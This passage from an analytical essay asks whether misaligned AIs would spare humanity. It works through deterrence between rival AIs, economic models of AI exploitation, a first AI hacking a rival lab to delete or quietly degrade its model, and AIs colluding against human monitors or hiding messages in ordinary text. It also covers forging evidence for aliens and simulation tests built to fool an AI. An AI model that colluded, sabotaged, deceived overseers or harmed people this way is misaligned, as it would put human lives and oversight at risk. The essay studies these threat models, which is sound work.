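Hanson's work suggests that such an agreement would be easier to enforce early. In a March 1998 email about his model, he wrote that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead of the wave grow roughly exponentially with their lead. He later argued that while the centre was growing quickly, it could still punish colonists who broke away by sending richer and more advanced forces after them. An agreement about the Earth would apply while the AIs were still close together and growing quickly. Cheating would also be hard to hide, because factories large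 enough to overheat a planet give off heat that a rival could see from space.

The essayist A. Nobody objects that a single uncooperative AI would ruin any agreement, since all the others would then have to strike first to be safe, and compares this to the spread of nuclear weapons. But most countries never built nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has launched a nuclear first strike against another. One AI that refused to cooperate would force the rest to attack each other only if it could defeat them all or if they couldn't tell which one it was. Otherwise they would do better to join forces against it. But if it could make the Earth uninhabitable before they stopped it, their cooperation wouldn't save people.

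An agreement between AIs would protect people only if it also covered them, and the AIs could leave them out. One AI that cared slightly about people might be enough to prevent that. If A valued human survival at a billionth of everything it could gain and B didn't value it at all, B would lose less than a trillionth by joining A in waiting three days to spare people, and A could easily compensate B. If neither cared about people, they could avoid fighting each other and still let everyone die.

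## Whether rival AIs would protect people or punish an attacker

If an AI doesn't care about people, and people can no longer fight back, a rival AI might still give it a reason to leave them alone. The rival could threaten to punish an attack on people, or shelter people because it wanted something from them.

### How large a threat is needed

A threat of punishment deters an attack if

chance of detection × chance of punishment once detected × loss if punished > gain from attacking

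Suppose two equal AIs, A and B, each expect to end up with half of everything. B threatens to destroy A if A attacks people. If B carried out the threat, A would lose everything it had, including anything it gained from the attack. The last column gives the chance that B detects an attack multiplied by the chance that B then punishes A.

| What A gains by attacking | What A would then have to lose | Combined chance needed to deter A |
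|---|---|---|
| A billionth of everything, by taking what people live on once AI industry is mostly in space | 50% | 2 in a billion |
| 1.7%, by a three-day head start over B | 51.7% | 3.3% |
| 25%, by seizing people's half of the world's energy early on | 75% | 33% |
| 50%, by destroying B as well | 100% | 50% |

An attack for a tiny gain is very easy to deter. B wouldn't even have to threaten to destroy A, because A could lose more than a billionth of everything if B refused to trade with it for a while.

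An attack that also destroys B is much harder to deter. If it works, nobody is left to punish A, so the only penalty A faces is the risk that the attack fails. A will go ahead if it thinks it has a better than even chance of winning. B's promise to avenge people doesn't deter A any further, since A is already at war with B.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts that deterrence makes sense against a powerful AI outside human control. It argues that such an AI is unlikely to weigh losses against gains in the way deterrence requires, and that sanctions, lawsuits and even military force may stop working once the AI can copy itself and secure its own energy and computing power. The first argument is not very convincing, because an AI that plans well enough to be dangerous can presumably make that comparison. The lack of anything to threaten it with is a real problem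 for governments, but less of one for a rival AI with similar abilities.

### What the rival would need

To deter an attack on people, B would have to meet four conditions:

- It has to notice. Billions of deaths would be hard to miss, but B would also have to know who caused them. A could release a virus that looked natural, or leave evidence pointing to another AI.
- It has to be strong enough to make A lose more than A gained. For a small gain, that takes very little strength.
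- It has to survive the fight in good enough shape to hit back. An AI with copies in many places, some of them off the Earth, would be better placed than one that ran in a single data centre.
- It has to have its own reason to act for people.

The last condition seems the hardest to meet. Punishing A wouldn't bring the dead back, and a war with A might destroy a tenth of what B owns. Even if B valued human survival at a millionth of everything it owns, it would do better not to retaliate, and A could predict that. B's threat would be credible if B had a reputation to protect, had bound itself to retaliate, or took the attack as a sign that A would attack it next. It would also be more credible if B could step in while most people were still alive.

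The more AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one cares about people. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. People would then have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome if a single AI took control, but with a great many AIs, about a tenth would be on humanity's side. They tentatively conclude that people are safer with many AIs, partly because even a weak party can have some influence in a coalition, as small states do. They acknowledge that people could die as bystanders if the AIs kept fighting.

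If each of 20 AIs had an independent 10 percent chance of sharing human values, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. But developers train their models on similar text with similar methods, so a flaw in one may appear in all of them. If the AIs' values were perfectly correlated, the chance would be only 10 percent. One friendly AI out of 20 also might not be able to stop the rest, though it might deter them from killing people for a very small gain.

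### Thompson's case for self-interest

An AI that doesn't care about people might still protect them because their work is useful to it. The economist Henry Thompson argues in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025) that this incentive would restrain even a superintelligence that gave human welfare no weight. In his example, an AI that makes paperclips wants zinc, which people own, and can either buy it or steal it. Thompson weakens humanity's position in stages.

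**People can punish theft.** Stealing is the AI's best option if people don't punish it and its worst if they do. Suppose people would lose 40 from a theft and 30 from punishing the AI. The AI can foresee that they would punish it, so it buys the zinc. If they would lose 60 from punishing it, they would put up with the theft, so the AI steals. Thompson applies the same reasoning to pollution from the AI's factories.

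**People who can't punish theft can still leave.** In Thompson's scenario, several equally strong AIs each control a territory. An AI can take everything its people have, or skim, taking little enough that they stay. If it takes everything, they move some of their production to a rival's territory and never bring it back. The AIs therefore compete for people by robbing them less, which Thompson calls a "market for theft".

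Let *S* be what the AI gets in the period when it takes everything, *s* what it gets in each later period, and *T* what it gets in each period by skimming. Let *d* be its patience, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much it values income in the next period compared with the same income now. Skimming for ever is worth

*T* + *dT* + *d*²*T* + … = *T* / (1 − *d*)

and taking everything at the start is worth

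*S* + *ds* / (1 − *d*)

The AI skims if the value of skimming is at least as large. Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) gives *T* ≥ *S* − *d*(*S* − *s*), which rearranges to

*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The left side is what the AI loses in the next period by driving people away, discounted for the wait. The right side is the extra it gets now by taking everything.

Suppose that *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 10. The AI skims if 90*d* is at least 70, so *d* must be at least 0.78. If people take a year to react, which makes a period one year, the AI can discount the future by up to 22 percent a year and still prefer to skim. If they take ten years, it can discount the future by only about 2.5 percent a year.

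**People can't leave.** They may face a single dominant AI, or several AIs that collude. Thompson borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a country has a stake in its prosperity. If the AI takes everything one year, people have no reason to produce more than they need the next, and the AI's income falls. So it taxes them instead, again provided that it is patient enough. Thompson expects it to be, because software has no natural lifespan. Some researchers have proposed training AIs to care only about the near future as a safety measure, but he warns that this might make powerful AIs more predatory.

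Thompson accepts that such an AI would be an autocrat or a slave owner, but argues that a patient slave owner would still feed, educate and heal its slaves if that increased what it could extract from them.

**The AI has only one chance to take anything.** It has no future income from people to protect, so it will steal any surplus it finds. But people can choose to produce only what they need to live on, leaving almost nothing worth stealing. The AI can then ignore them or pay them now for zinc they will make later. If zinc is worth 50 to it on delivery and leaving people alone is worth 20, it pays in advance as long as it values later income at 40 percent or more of income now. The model comes from economist Peter Leeson's research on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

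Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't escape it, and it is short-sighted.

### When machines can do the work

Thompson assumes that an AI gains more by keeping people productive than by using their land and energy itself. In the model, the AI cannot replace people with machines.

Suppose the AI can take everything people have, worth 100, and spend 500 on machines that yield 60 per period, starting in the next period. The machines use the land and energy people lived on, so people don't survive. The table shows each option's total value to the AI.

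| Patience (*d*) | Tax people for ever | Take everything once, then what little is left | Replace people with machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 110 | −340 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 190 | 140 |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 1,090 | 5,540 |

A very impatient AI robs people, a moderately patient one taxes them, and one with a *d* above about 0.93 replaces them with machines, which eventually repay the investment. In Thompson's model, people are safer when an AI is more patient. But once an AI can replace people, the long lifespan that he finds reassuring gives it a reason to get rid of them.

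The machines don't have to be as productive as people. If people make 100 and the AI takes 30, they keep 70 for their own use. Machines that made only 60 would still give the AI twice as much, because it could take everything they made. As AI industry grew, machines would probably take fewer resources to build, so even AIs that were less patient would prefer them.

Thompson replies in a footnote that comparative advantage would keep human labour valuable, since an AI's computing power might be better used to design spacecraft than to make zinc. But the AI might still gain more by taking people's resources than by trading with them, as in Yudkowsky's example of Freedonia and Sylvania.

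Replacement also weakens Thompson's other safeguards. A rival AI that doesn't want refugees' work has no reason to welcome them, since they can't bring their land or sunlight with them. Withholding future production won't deter an AI that wants things that already exist. Even if nobody has mined the zinc in a piece of land, for example, an AI can take the land.

Near the end of the paper, Thompson argues that an AI that needs nothing from people would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them as a side effect, for example by polluting, and that they might be able to pay it to stop. It is hard to see what they could pay with if the AI has no use for anything they make. Thompson's model therefore seems most useful for a period in which AIs are too strong to punish but still depend on human workers. It gives a good reason to expect exploitation rather than extinction in that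 period, but little basis for predicting what happens afterwards.

### A balance of power

Rivals could also protect people without meaning to, if each AI was too worried about the others to do anything aggressive. Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist, makes this argument in *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (2025), a post on his blog Continuations. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war because each could destroy the other, which was possible only because spies had passed the secret of the bomb to the Soviets. He would therefore rather have many superintelligences than one, since an AI that tried to dominate the world would expect the others to attack it.

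Wenger adds that AIs might try not to attract attention. In Liu Cixin's *Three-Body Problem* novels, civilisations stay silent because more advanced ones destroy any they detect. An AI in a similar position might keep working on its goals but avoid gathering enough resources to be noticed. This would help people a great deal, since an AI afraid of being noticed wouldn't cover the planet with factories or kill eight billion people.

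But an AI that expects its rivals to attack as soon as they find it also has a reason to strike first, or to grow as fast as it can while hidden. Nuclear deterrence has worked partly because each side could hit back after losing most of its cities. AIs would need something similar, such as backup copies that no attacker could find. Even then, deterrence would protect the AIs from each other, and it would protect people only if at least one AI treated an attack on people as an attack on itself. Wenger himself mentions that the AIs might gang up on humanity.

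In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares misaligned AIs with criminals, whom a generally law-abiding society can contain. A world of many AIs could shut down a rogue one if enough of the others were aligned and if attacking wasn't much easier than defending. It would also give people more than one attempt at alignment, because a flawed first AI would soon be out of date. Millidge thinks that today's alignment methods came from this kind of trial and error, and that researchers in 2015 could not have worked out how to align GPT-4 without having seen anything like it.

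Much depends on whether the law-abiding majority lasts. Millidge suggests that AIs could drift away from human values just by learning from each other, because nearly any change in their values would move them further from ours. Rendall and colleagues also warn that an AI may not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems.

### Why the first AI might allow no rivals

A balance of power requires more than one AI to become powerful, and the first to do so might prevent the others from catching up. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the question of how likely a single AI is to end up in control the polarity problem. In their basic model, the first AI attacks as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it can. The second AI is beaten if

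attack time < lag time + defence time

Lag time is the time between the first AI starting to develop and the second one starting. Attack time is how long a developed AI needs to plan and carry out an attack, and defence time is how long it needs to plan and carry out a defence. The time an AI takes to develop doesn't matter if it is the same for both AIs, because it delays the attack and the defence equally.

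| Lag (days) | Time to attack (days) | Time to defend (days) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | The first AI wins, since 6 < 63 |
| 10 | 12 | 3 | The first AI wins, since 12 < 13 |
| 5 | 12 | 3 | Both survive, since 12 > 8 |

In the middle case, the second AI can prepare its defence four times as fast as the first can prepare an attack, but it still loses because it starts ten days late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider someone who expects a lag of months and an attack time of days. With their illustrative probabilities, the chance that one AI ends up in control is at least 92 percent.

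The model assumes that an attack always succeeds against an undefended rival, that each AI knows which is ahead, and that they can't make a deal. If the leader were less sure of winning, the threat of retaliation might deter it, or it might offer the other AI a share. But if the follower is catching up quickly, the two AIs face the same commitment problem as an AI and humanity, and the leader has a reason to attack while it still can.

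Millidge suggests that the leading AI's quickest way to sabotage a rival would probably be to hack the rival laboratory's computers. It could then delete the rival model or introduce small errors that made the model worse without anyone noticing. A biological weapon aimed at the laboratory's staff might take weeks or months. Gaining political power or buying up all the computer chips would probably take too long in a close race.

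These methods differ widely in how many people they would kill. Hacking a data centre needn't hurt anyone, while a plague might spread far beyond the laboratory. So even if the first AI suppresses all its rivals, people might survive the attack. They would then depend on an AI that no other AI could punish.

Whether the leading AI can win depends partly on how fast it pulls ahead. Millidge argues that to keep widening its lead, an AI would have to double its abilities in much less time than the length of that lead. Training a new model now takes about three to six months, so an AI with a three-month lead would finish at most one new model before its rival caught up to where the leader had started. New chips and power stations also take months or years to build. For these reasons he weakly doubts that a leader would pull away like this, though he notes that an AI might find ways to improve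 itself without retraining.

This is a good argument against one AI becoming vastly more capable than the rest within days. It is a weaker argument against early suppression, because the leading AI may not need so large an advantage. If it can sabotage a rival in a week, and the rival is three months behind and doesn't expect an attack, a modest advantage in hacking could be enough. People could make this less likely by securing laboratories before any AI can attack them.

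### Would AIs side with one another?

If several AIs survive, they may prefer a deal with each other to a stand-off. In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compares two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. Companies can trade, which requires bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, which avoids some of that but makes it harder to ensure that everyone in the company works for its goals. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, because they could create a third AI to act for both.

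Suppose two AIs, A and B, could fight a war that A would have a 60 percent chance of winning and that would destroy a fifth of all resources. From fighting, A could expect to end up with 48 percent of the original resources and B with 32 percent. Both do better if they build a third AI that devotes 60 percent of all resources to A's goals and 40 percent to B's. They then no longer need laws or courts to keep the peace between them, which undermines the hope that those laws would also protect people.

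In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect catastrophe, Yudkowsky argues that 20 superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humanity. He thinks setting them to watch each other would fail for the same reason. In his example, an AI that wants staples designs a nanotechnology system, and people ask an AI that wants paperclips to check it for danger. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that let the design through. If the checker can verify the commitment, it has a strong reason to approve the design.

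People can't join such a deal because they can't tell whether an AI's commitment is real. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares this to buying a used car. A salesman who sees that you can't tell a working car from a broken one will sell you a broken one, but he may deal honestly with a mechanic, who can tell.

### How AIs might trust each other

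MIRI researchers have proved that reading another agent's code can make cooperation possible. They designed a program called FairBot to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. FairBot reads the other program's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

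The proof uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, to resolve the apparent circularity of each FairBot's cooperation depending on the other's. Under the theorem, if you can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", you can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If it were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and both cooperate.

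FairBot is a short program that anyone can read, whereas a modern AI is a network of billions of numbers, and its goals may be spread across them in a way that even the AI can't separate out. An AI could also show a rival one set of code and run another, or keep copies of itself on computers the rival doesn't know about. Even if the AIs knew each other's goals, they would still have to agree on how to divide the gains.

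Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a method that requires less trust. Two AIs could supervise the building of a third and hand over power to it a little at a time. If they handed over 1 percent at each step, an AI that cheated might gain about 1 percent and lose the rest of the deal, so even a modest chance of being caught would deter it. This plan seems workable if the two AIs can check the third's design. Otherwise, each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

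Mutual inspection may not be necessary, though. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that powerful parties often cooperate against weaker ones even when they hate each other, as colonial powers did when they divided territory. They can do this without loyalty because they talk to each other faster and more often than the weaker party can talk to any of them, so they can improve on any offer it makes. AIs could also hide messages to each other in ordinary text that people had asked them to write.

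This is more persuasive than the argument from code because it doesn't depend on a special ability to read minds. But it shows only that AIs would often have the chance to leave people out. A reply to the post argues that AIs partly aligned with humanity would form one coalition and the rest would form another, much as democracies allied against the Axis powers in the Second World War. AIs that cared about people would find it easier to agree because they had that in common. The two coalitions could still make a deal, but people would then have advocates in the negotiations.

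K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, objects to the assumption that all AIs would band together. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for a selfish superintelligence. One condition is that a plot can succeed only if every AI keeps quiet. If ten AIs check a dangerous design and each has an independent 20 percent chance of reporting a plot, the chance that at least one does is 89 percent. If all ten are copies of the same model and always decide alike, that chance falls to 20 percent. Giving AIs different training, no shared memory and rewards for exposing each other should therefore make collusion riskier.

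Such measures are most useful while people still decide what AIs work on and can act on a report. Yudkowsky's claim is about AIs that can reason reliably about each other's code, which present AIs are not known to be able to do. People might therefore be able to play AIs off against each other for some time, but this would become less reliable as the AIs improved.

A merger wouldn't necessarily be fatal to people. If A valued human survival at a millionth of everything and B didn't value it at all, a merged AI that gave A's goals a 60 percent weight would value it at 0.6 millionths. That is 600 times the billionth that sparing people might take, and the AIs would no longer be in a race that increased the share needed. If neither A nor B cared about people, the merged AI wouldn't either, and no rival would be left on Earth to punish it for killing them.

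## Whether other civilisations or simulators would punish an AI that destroyed its makers

An AI with no rivals left on Earth might still be punished for destroying humanity, either by another civilisation it meets in space or, if its world is a simulation, by whoever is running it to see how the AI behaves. Since sparing people would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, even a small chance of punishment might be enough to deter it.

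### When an AI would meet anyone

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Hanson, Martin and colleagues, sets out the "grabby aliens" model, which gives one estimate of when an AI from Earth would meet another civilisation. A grabby civilisation expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. No civilisation like ours can arise inside those regions.

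The model begins with the puzzle that our civilisation seems to have appeared strangely early. If life must get through *n* very unlikely "hard steps" to produce a civilisation, the chance that a planet completes them within a given time rises as the *n*th power of that time. Biologists use the same formula for cancer, which typically needs six or seven rare mutations in a single cell. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as the Earth is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Some small stars will last more than a thousand times as long as the sun, so if their planets are habitable, almost all civilisations should appear in the distant future.

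Hanson and colleagues explain this by arguing that grabby civilisations will fill the universe before most of those planets can produce a civilisation, so anyone who sees an empty sky must have appeared early. The empty sky also suggests that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light. We would probably see slower ones as patches much larger than the full moon. Faster ones would already have reached most of the places from which they could be seen.

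The table gives the time until a civilisation from Earth would meet another, in two of the scenarios they simulated.

| Share of cases in which they have met | Half the speed of light, power of 6 | Three-quarters of the speed of light, power of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 million years | 6 million years |
| 25% | 488 million years | 188 million years |
| 75% | 2.2 billion years | 882 million years |

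An AI's probes travelling at half the speed of light would cover about 240 million light years in 488 million years, roughly a hundred times the distance to Andromeda. A quiet civilisation could be closer, but this is also unlikely under the model. On its middle estimate, we should expect one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if more than 10,000 civilisations stay quiet for each one that expands.

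These figures depend heavily on the hard steps, which Kipping notes in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) that other researchers have forcefully challenged. Using a simpler model without these steps, he finds that civilisations expanding at a tenth of the speed of light would already fill half the universe if about one galaxy in a million had produced one. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. Our existence therefore suggests that expanding civilisations are very rare, but it doesn't limit how rare they could be, and an AI from Earth might never meet one. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) adds that the grabby aliens explanation fits poorly with the assumption that the universe is much the same everywhere, since it puts us in an unusually empty region.

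Other civilisations might also be nearer than the model implies. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand without producing anything our telescopes would notice. An AI therefore could not be sure whether it would meet another civilisation.

### Sparing people as insurance

Suppose an AI expects to meet strangers eventually but doesn't know how powerful they will be or what they will want. Because killing people is irreversible, sparing them leaves the AI with more options. If some strangers would attack an AI that had killed its makers, or refuse to trade with it, sparing people would protect the AI against that risk while using few of its resources. It might also signal that the AI can restrain itself, plan ahead and tolerate weaker neighbours.

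Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to inspect each other's minds, which would make it unnecessary to spare humans as a signal of good intentions. But an AI that let a stranger read its code would also expose its weaknesses, and the stranger might be more intelligent. Pointing to the humans it had spared would avoid that risk.

Sparing its makers is weak evidence that an AI is trustworthy, because it takes so little that a treacherous AI would do it too. If betraying its partners would gain it 1 percent of everything, it would give up a billionth to look trustworthy. Killing its makers may be a stronger signal, because if nearly every AI spares its makers when doing so takes almost nothing, one that killed them would look unusually reckless.

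Whether the insurance is worthwhile depends on a string of probabilities. Suppose that the AI has a 50 percent chance of meeting another civilisation. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance that the strangers find out what happened to people, a 10 percent chance that they then care, and a 10 percent chance that they then act on it, which would lose the AI 1 percent of everything. The expected loss from killing people is

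0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 5 in a million

or 5,000 times the billionth that sparing them might take. These numbers are invented, but they could be far too high and the argument would still work.

The threat of punishment would deter only a very patient AI. If the AI would not meet another civilisation for 488 million years, and it valued each year about one part in 60 million less than the year before, it would care too little about the punishment to spare anyone. Humans discount the future by something like a few percent a year.

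### Whether strangers would find out, care and act

A civilisation 240 million light years away would now see the Earth as it was around the time of the first dinosaurs. Light showing what the AI did would arrive before its probes, but an observer at that distance probably couldn't tell whether people were still alive. Most of the evidence would have to come from the AI, which could forge it. It could kill everyone and grow a new population from stored genetic records shortly before meeting the other civilisation, or keep a few thousand people and drug them to look happy.

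If strangers expect an AI to forge evidence that it spared people, they will ignore that evidence, and the AI will have no reason to produce it honestly. An AI that had really spared people could invite inspectors or let strangers search its memory. But strangers who could search its memory could judge its character directly, and would ask about people only if they cared about them for some other reason.

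Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that other civilisations or simulators would care if an AI destroyed its makers. In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page of their book's supplement, they argue that other AIs would not regard killing humans as the kind of betrayal they had to fear themselves, because humans can't join the verified deals that AIs make with one another.

Even civilisations that didn't feel threatened by an AI that destroyed humanity might disapprove of it. Some might be run by biological creatures that kept control of their AIs, or by AIs that still serve their makers. But their disapproval might not lead them to do much. Australia, for example, took Japan to the International Court of Justice over whaling and won in 2014, and the two countries agreed a trade deal a week later.

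Punishing the AI would also mean losses for the punishers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs that meet in space to be fairly evenly matched, because technology has limits and an AI would probably reach them long before it crossed between galaxies. Those who met the AI in space would therefore find it as hard to threaten war credibly as a rival AI on Earth would. They could more safely refuse to trade with it, but they would lose the benefits of that trade too.

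Finally, some other civilisations or simulators might prefer people dead. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI worried about remote possibilities should also consider that an alien might be upset if it *didn't* kill the humans. Turchin (2021) argues in *Message to Any Future AI* that the two cases aren't symmetrical, because an AI that spares people can still kill them later. This gives the AI a good reason to wait while it learns more, but not to spare people permanently.

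A better reply is that the two risks cancel out only if they are almost exactly equal. In the example above, the expected loss from killing people is five in a million. If the expected loss from sparing them were 1 percent smaller, the difference would still be 50 times what it takes to spare them. The AI only needs some reason to think that friends of its makers are slightly more common than enemies. It probably has such a reason, because creatures that evolved and then built AIs of their own seem more likely to sympathise with people than to want them dead.

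### Messages to aliens and to AIs

Some people propose making punishment more likely by using existing radio transmitters to ask other civilisations to treat any AI from Earth as it treated its creators. In return, we would promise to do the same with their AIs. We would also warn them that Earth may soon produce a dangerous AI and advise them not to run any program it sends.

The warning would really be meant for the AI on Earth, which would know that it had been sent and would be unable to overtake it. If the transmitters pointed at Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, the AI would have to wait five million years for a reply before it could be fairly sure that nobody there was listening.

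Critics object that sending a readable signal that far would take an enormous amount of energy, and that any civilisation old enough to matter probably has better ways of finding out about us. If the grabby aliens model is right, there is probably nobody in Andromeda to receive it. If anyone is there, the message might make them slightly more likely to care.

Turchin's essay is a letter to any AI that has begun to improve itself but is not yet a superintelligence, and it gives about 40 reasons not to exterminate humanity. He asks for a millionth of the AI's resources, which for an AI that ran the whole galaxy would be the energy of 100,000 stars. He estimates that the atoms in human bodies would be worth less than a hundred-billionth of its resources. He also worries about what AIs will learn from other writing about AI risk, since much of it treats deceiving its owners and seizing the world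 as normal behaviour for an AI.

Turchin thinks that publishing the letter raises humanity's chance of survival by about 1 percent. That seems optimistic, because a superintelligence could presumably think of all 40 reasons without help. The letter could have more effect on a weaker AI, or during training if it influenced what the AI came to want.

### Selling brain scans

An AI that wanted to prepare for meeting friendly aliens might not have to keep anyone alive. Soares, in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), suggests that it could scan people's brains before killing them and store the scans in case it later met aliens willing to buy them. The aliens might then run the scans and give the people a small part of their territory to live in. Soares points out that these people would depend on the competence and compassion of strangers, having lost everything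 else.

Scans of everyone now alive might fit in 130 grams of diamond, so an AI could use almost no resources to keep them as a precaution against meeting beings who cared about humanity, and still use the Earth as it liked.

The AI's choice between keeping scans and keeping people alive depends on what the buyers want. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of meeting buyers who would give a millionth of everything for the scans, and two millionths for people who had never died. Keeping people alive then raises what the AI can expect to receive by one part in 100 million. That is ten times the billionth that keeping them alive might take, so the AI does it. If the buyers regarded a copy as the same person and gave the same amount for either, the AI would keep only the scans. Buyers might also want the scans for purposes that have nothing to do with kindness.

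### Could the AI be in a test?

A simulator could check what happened to people far more easily than a distant alien could. Turchin recounts that in 2007 Rolf Nelson promised that if humanity ever built a friendly superintelligence, he would have it recreate the unfriendly AIs that people might have built instead, each in a simulated world. The superintelligence would switch off any that destroyed humanity there. An unfriendly AI in the real world would then have to wonder whether it was one of the copies.

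David Matolcsi developed the idea in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). In his version, the simulators give an AI ten planets in the real universe if it prevents other dangerous AIs, leaves people free on Earth for at least a billion years, and changes its own code so that it can never harm them. It must make this change before it becomes clever enough to tell whether its world is real. If it fails this test, the simulators may let it go on running on a server. Matolcsi prefers rewards to threats, partly on moral grounds and partly because, as Soares argues, an agent that gives in to threats will attract more of them.

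Soares and Yudkowsky think an AI could easily tell a simulation from the real world. Reality contains far more computing power than any simulation people could build, and a full explanation of how the AI came to exist. If the AI made a brilliant trade on the stock market, it could see a billion human-level trades made in response, which would be very hard to fake. These are good objections to a simulation that an AI company might build today, but they are weaker against Matolcsi's simulators, who would own galaxies, could tamper with the AI's senses and even its reasoning, and would only have to fool an AI that had just taken over one planet.

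Now suppose that an AI sees one chance in a million that it is being tested, and that sparing the Earth would lose it a billionth of everything if the world is real. It looks as though it should spare the Earth by a margin of a thousand to one. But an AI in a simulation has no real universe to lose, so what matters is what it would gain by passing. If *p* is the chance of a test, *R* the value of passing and *c* the loss from sparing people in the real world, the AI spares them if

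*pR* > (1 − *p*)*c*

With these numbers, *R* must be more than about a thousandth of everything the AI could get in the real universe.

| Value of passing the test, as a share of everything | Expected gain from sparing people | Expected loss | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | Spares them |
| 1 percent | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a billion | Spares them |
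| A ten-millionth | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in a billion | Kills them |

The top row fits an AI that mainly wants to survive, if passing the test guarantees its survival. The bottom row fits an AI that always wants more. Matolcsi thinks enough people would support giving such an AI about a ten-millionth of humanity's future resources, and for that reward the AI would need to see about a 1 percent chance of a test. A tiny chance of a test is therefore not enough unless the reward is enormous.

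Matolcsi thinks a test would be fairly likely, because a successful civilisation could run so many that most AIs in this position would be in one. Soares had already asked why simulators would reward kindness to humans and not, say, skill at making paperclips. Matolcsi answers that the beings most likely to simulate Earth just before superintelligence are the descendants of people who lived through it. Lucius Bushnaq replied that an unfriendly AI that had won could also run simulations, in which AIs do well by ignoring people, and that it might have far more resources to put into them. Matolcsi responded that the rewards would use most of the resources, and that people would give up more to save the Earth than an AI would to have it destroyed.

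Habryka thinks the simulations are mostly a distraction. In his view, people would be protected by a trade between the worlds where humanity succeeds and the worlds where it fails.

### Trade without contact

Two agents can sometimes cooperate without ever communicating. If you play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself in another room, your copy will make the same choice as you, so you will either both cooperate or both betray each other. Cooperation of this kind is called acausal trade, and in principle the two agents could be in different galaxies.

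Philosophers disagree about whether you should cooperate, and the standard test case is Newcomb's problem. An open box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor put the million in the closed box if and only if it foresaw that you would leave the $1,000. If the predictor is right with probability *a*, people who take only the closed box can expect *a* × $1 million, and people who take both can expect (1 − *a*) × $1 million + $1,000. The first figure is larger whenever *a* is above 50.05 percent.

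Under **causal decision theory**, you should choose the act that will cause the best results. In Newcomb's problem, your choice can't change whether the million is in the box, so you should take both boxes. An AI that reasons this way has no reason to spare people for the sake of agents it can never affect. It might still spare them if it expected to meet aliens or thought it was being tested, because it would then expect its behaviour to cause a reward.

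Under **evidential decision theory**, you choose the act you would be happiest to learn you had chosen. Taking one box is good news because it means the million is probably there. An AI might likewise spare people because this would be evidence that similar AIs elsewhere were sparing things it valued. But it might instead kill them if it thought ruthlessness was a sign of the kind of AI that succeeds.

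Under **functional decision theory**, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed, an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts that procedure. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has modelled the agent's procedure, so the agent should take one box. An AI that followed this theory and wanted paperclips would spare people if a distant civilisation could predict its choice and would make paperclips for it in return.

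Not everyone accepts the theory. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review, maintains that when both boxes are transparent the rational choice is to take both, even though people who take one usually end up richer. A more relevant objection here, from *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, is that even if such a theory is correct by its own standards, agents who use it won't necessarily gain more resources or become more common. The AI that takes over may not reason this way. Matolcsi therefore keeps the simulations in his plan, because they would also give a causal reasoner a motive to spare people.

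### Why the AI wouldn't cooperate out of friendliness

Soares's essay argues against the idea that an AI using functional decision theory would be nice to its makers in a spirit of cooperation. Such an AI cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. It would betray a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will do the same thing whatever the AI does.

Soares thinks that people who build an AI they don't understand can't make a deal with it, because they would have to release it only if it would really keep its promise later, and they can't tell whether it would. Suppose they look at its code, guess that there is a 50 percent chance it will give them half the universe, and release it because they like those odds. They would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same, so the AI gains nothing by keeping its promise. Soares adds that people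 who could read an AI's distant intentions well enough to avoid this problem could probably build a friendly one instead.

This argument is convincing about a bargain between an AI and its builders, but it doesn't rule out a reward from someone else who can predict the AI much better than its builders can.

### Who would pay, and why for us

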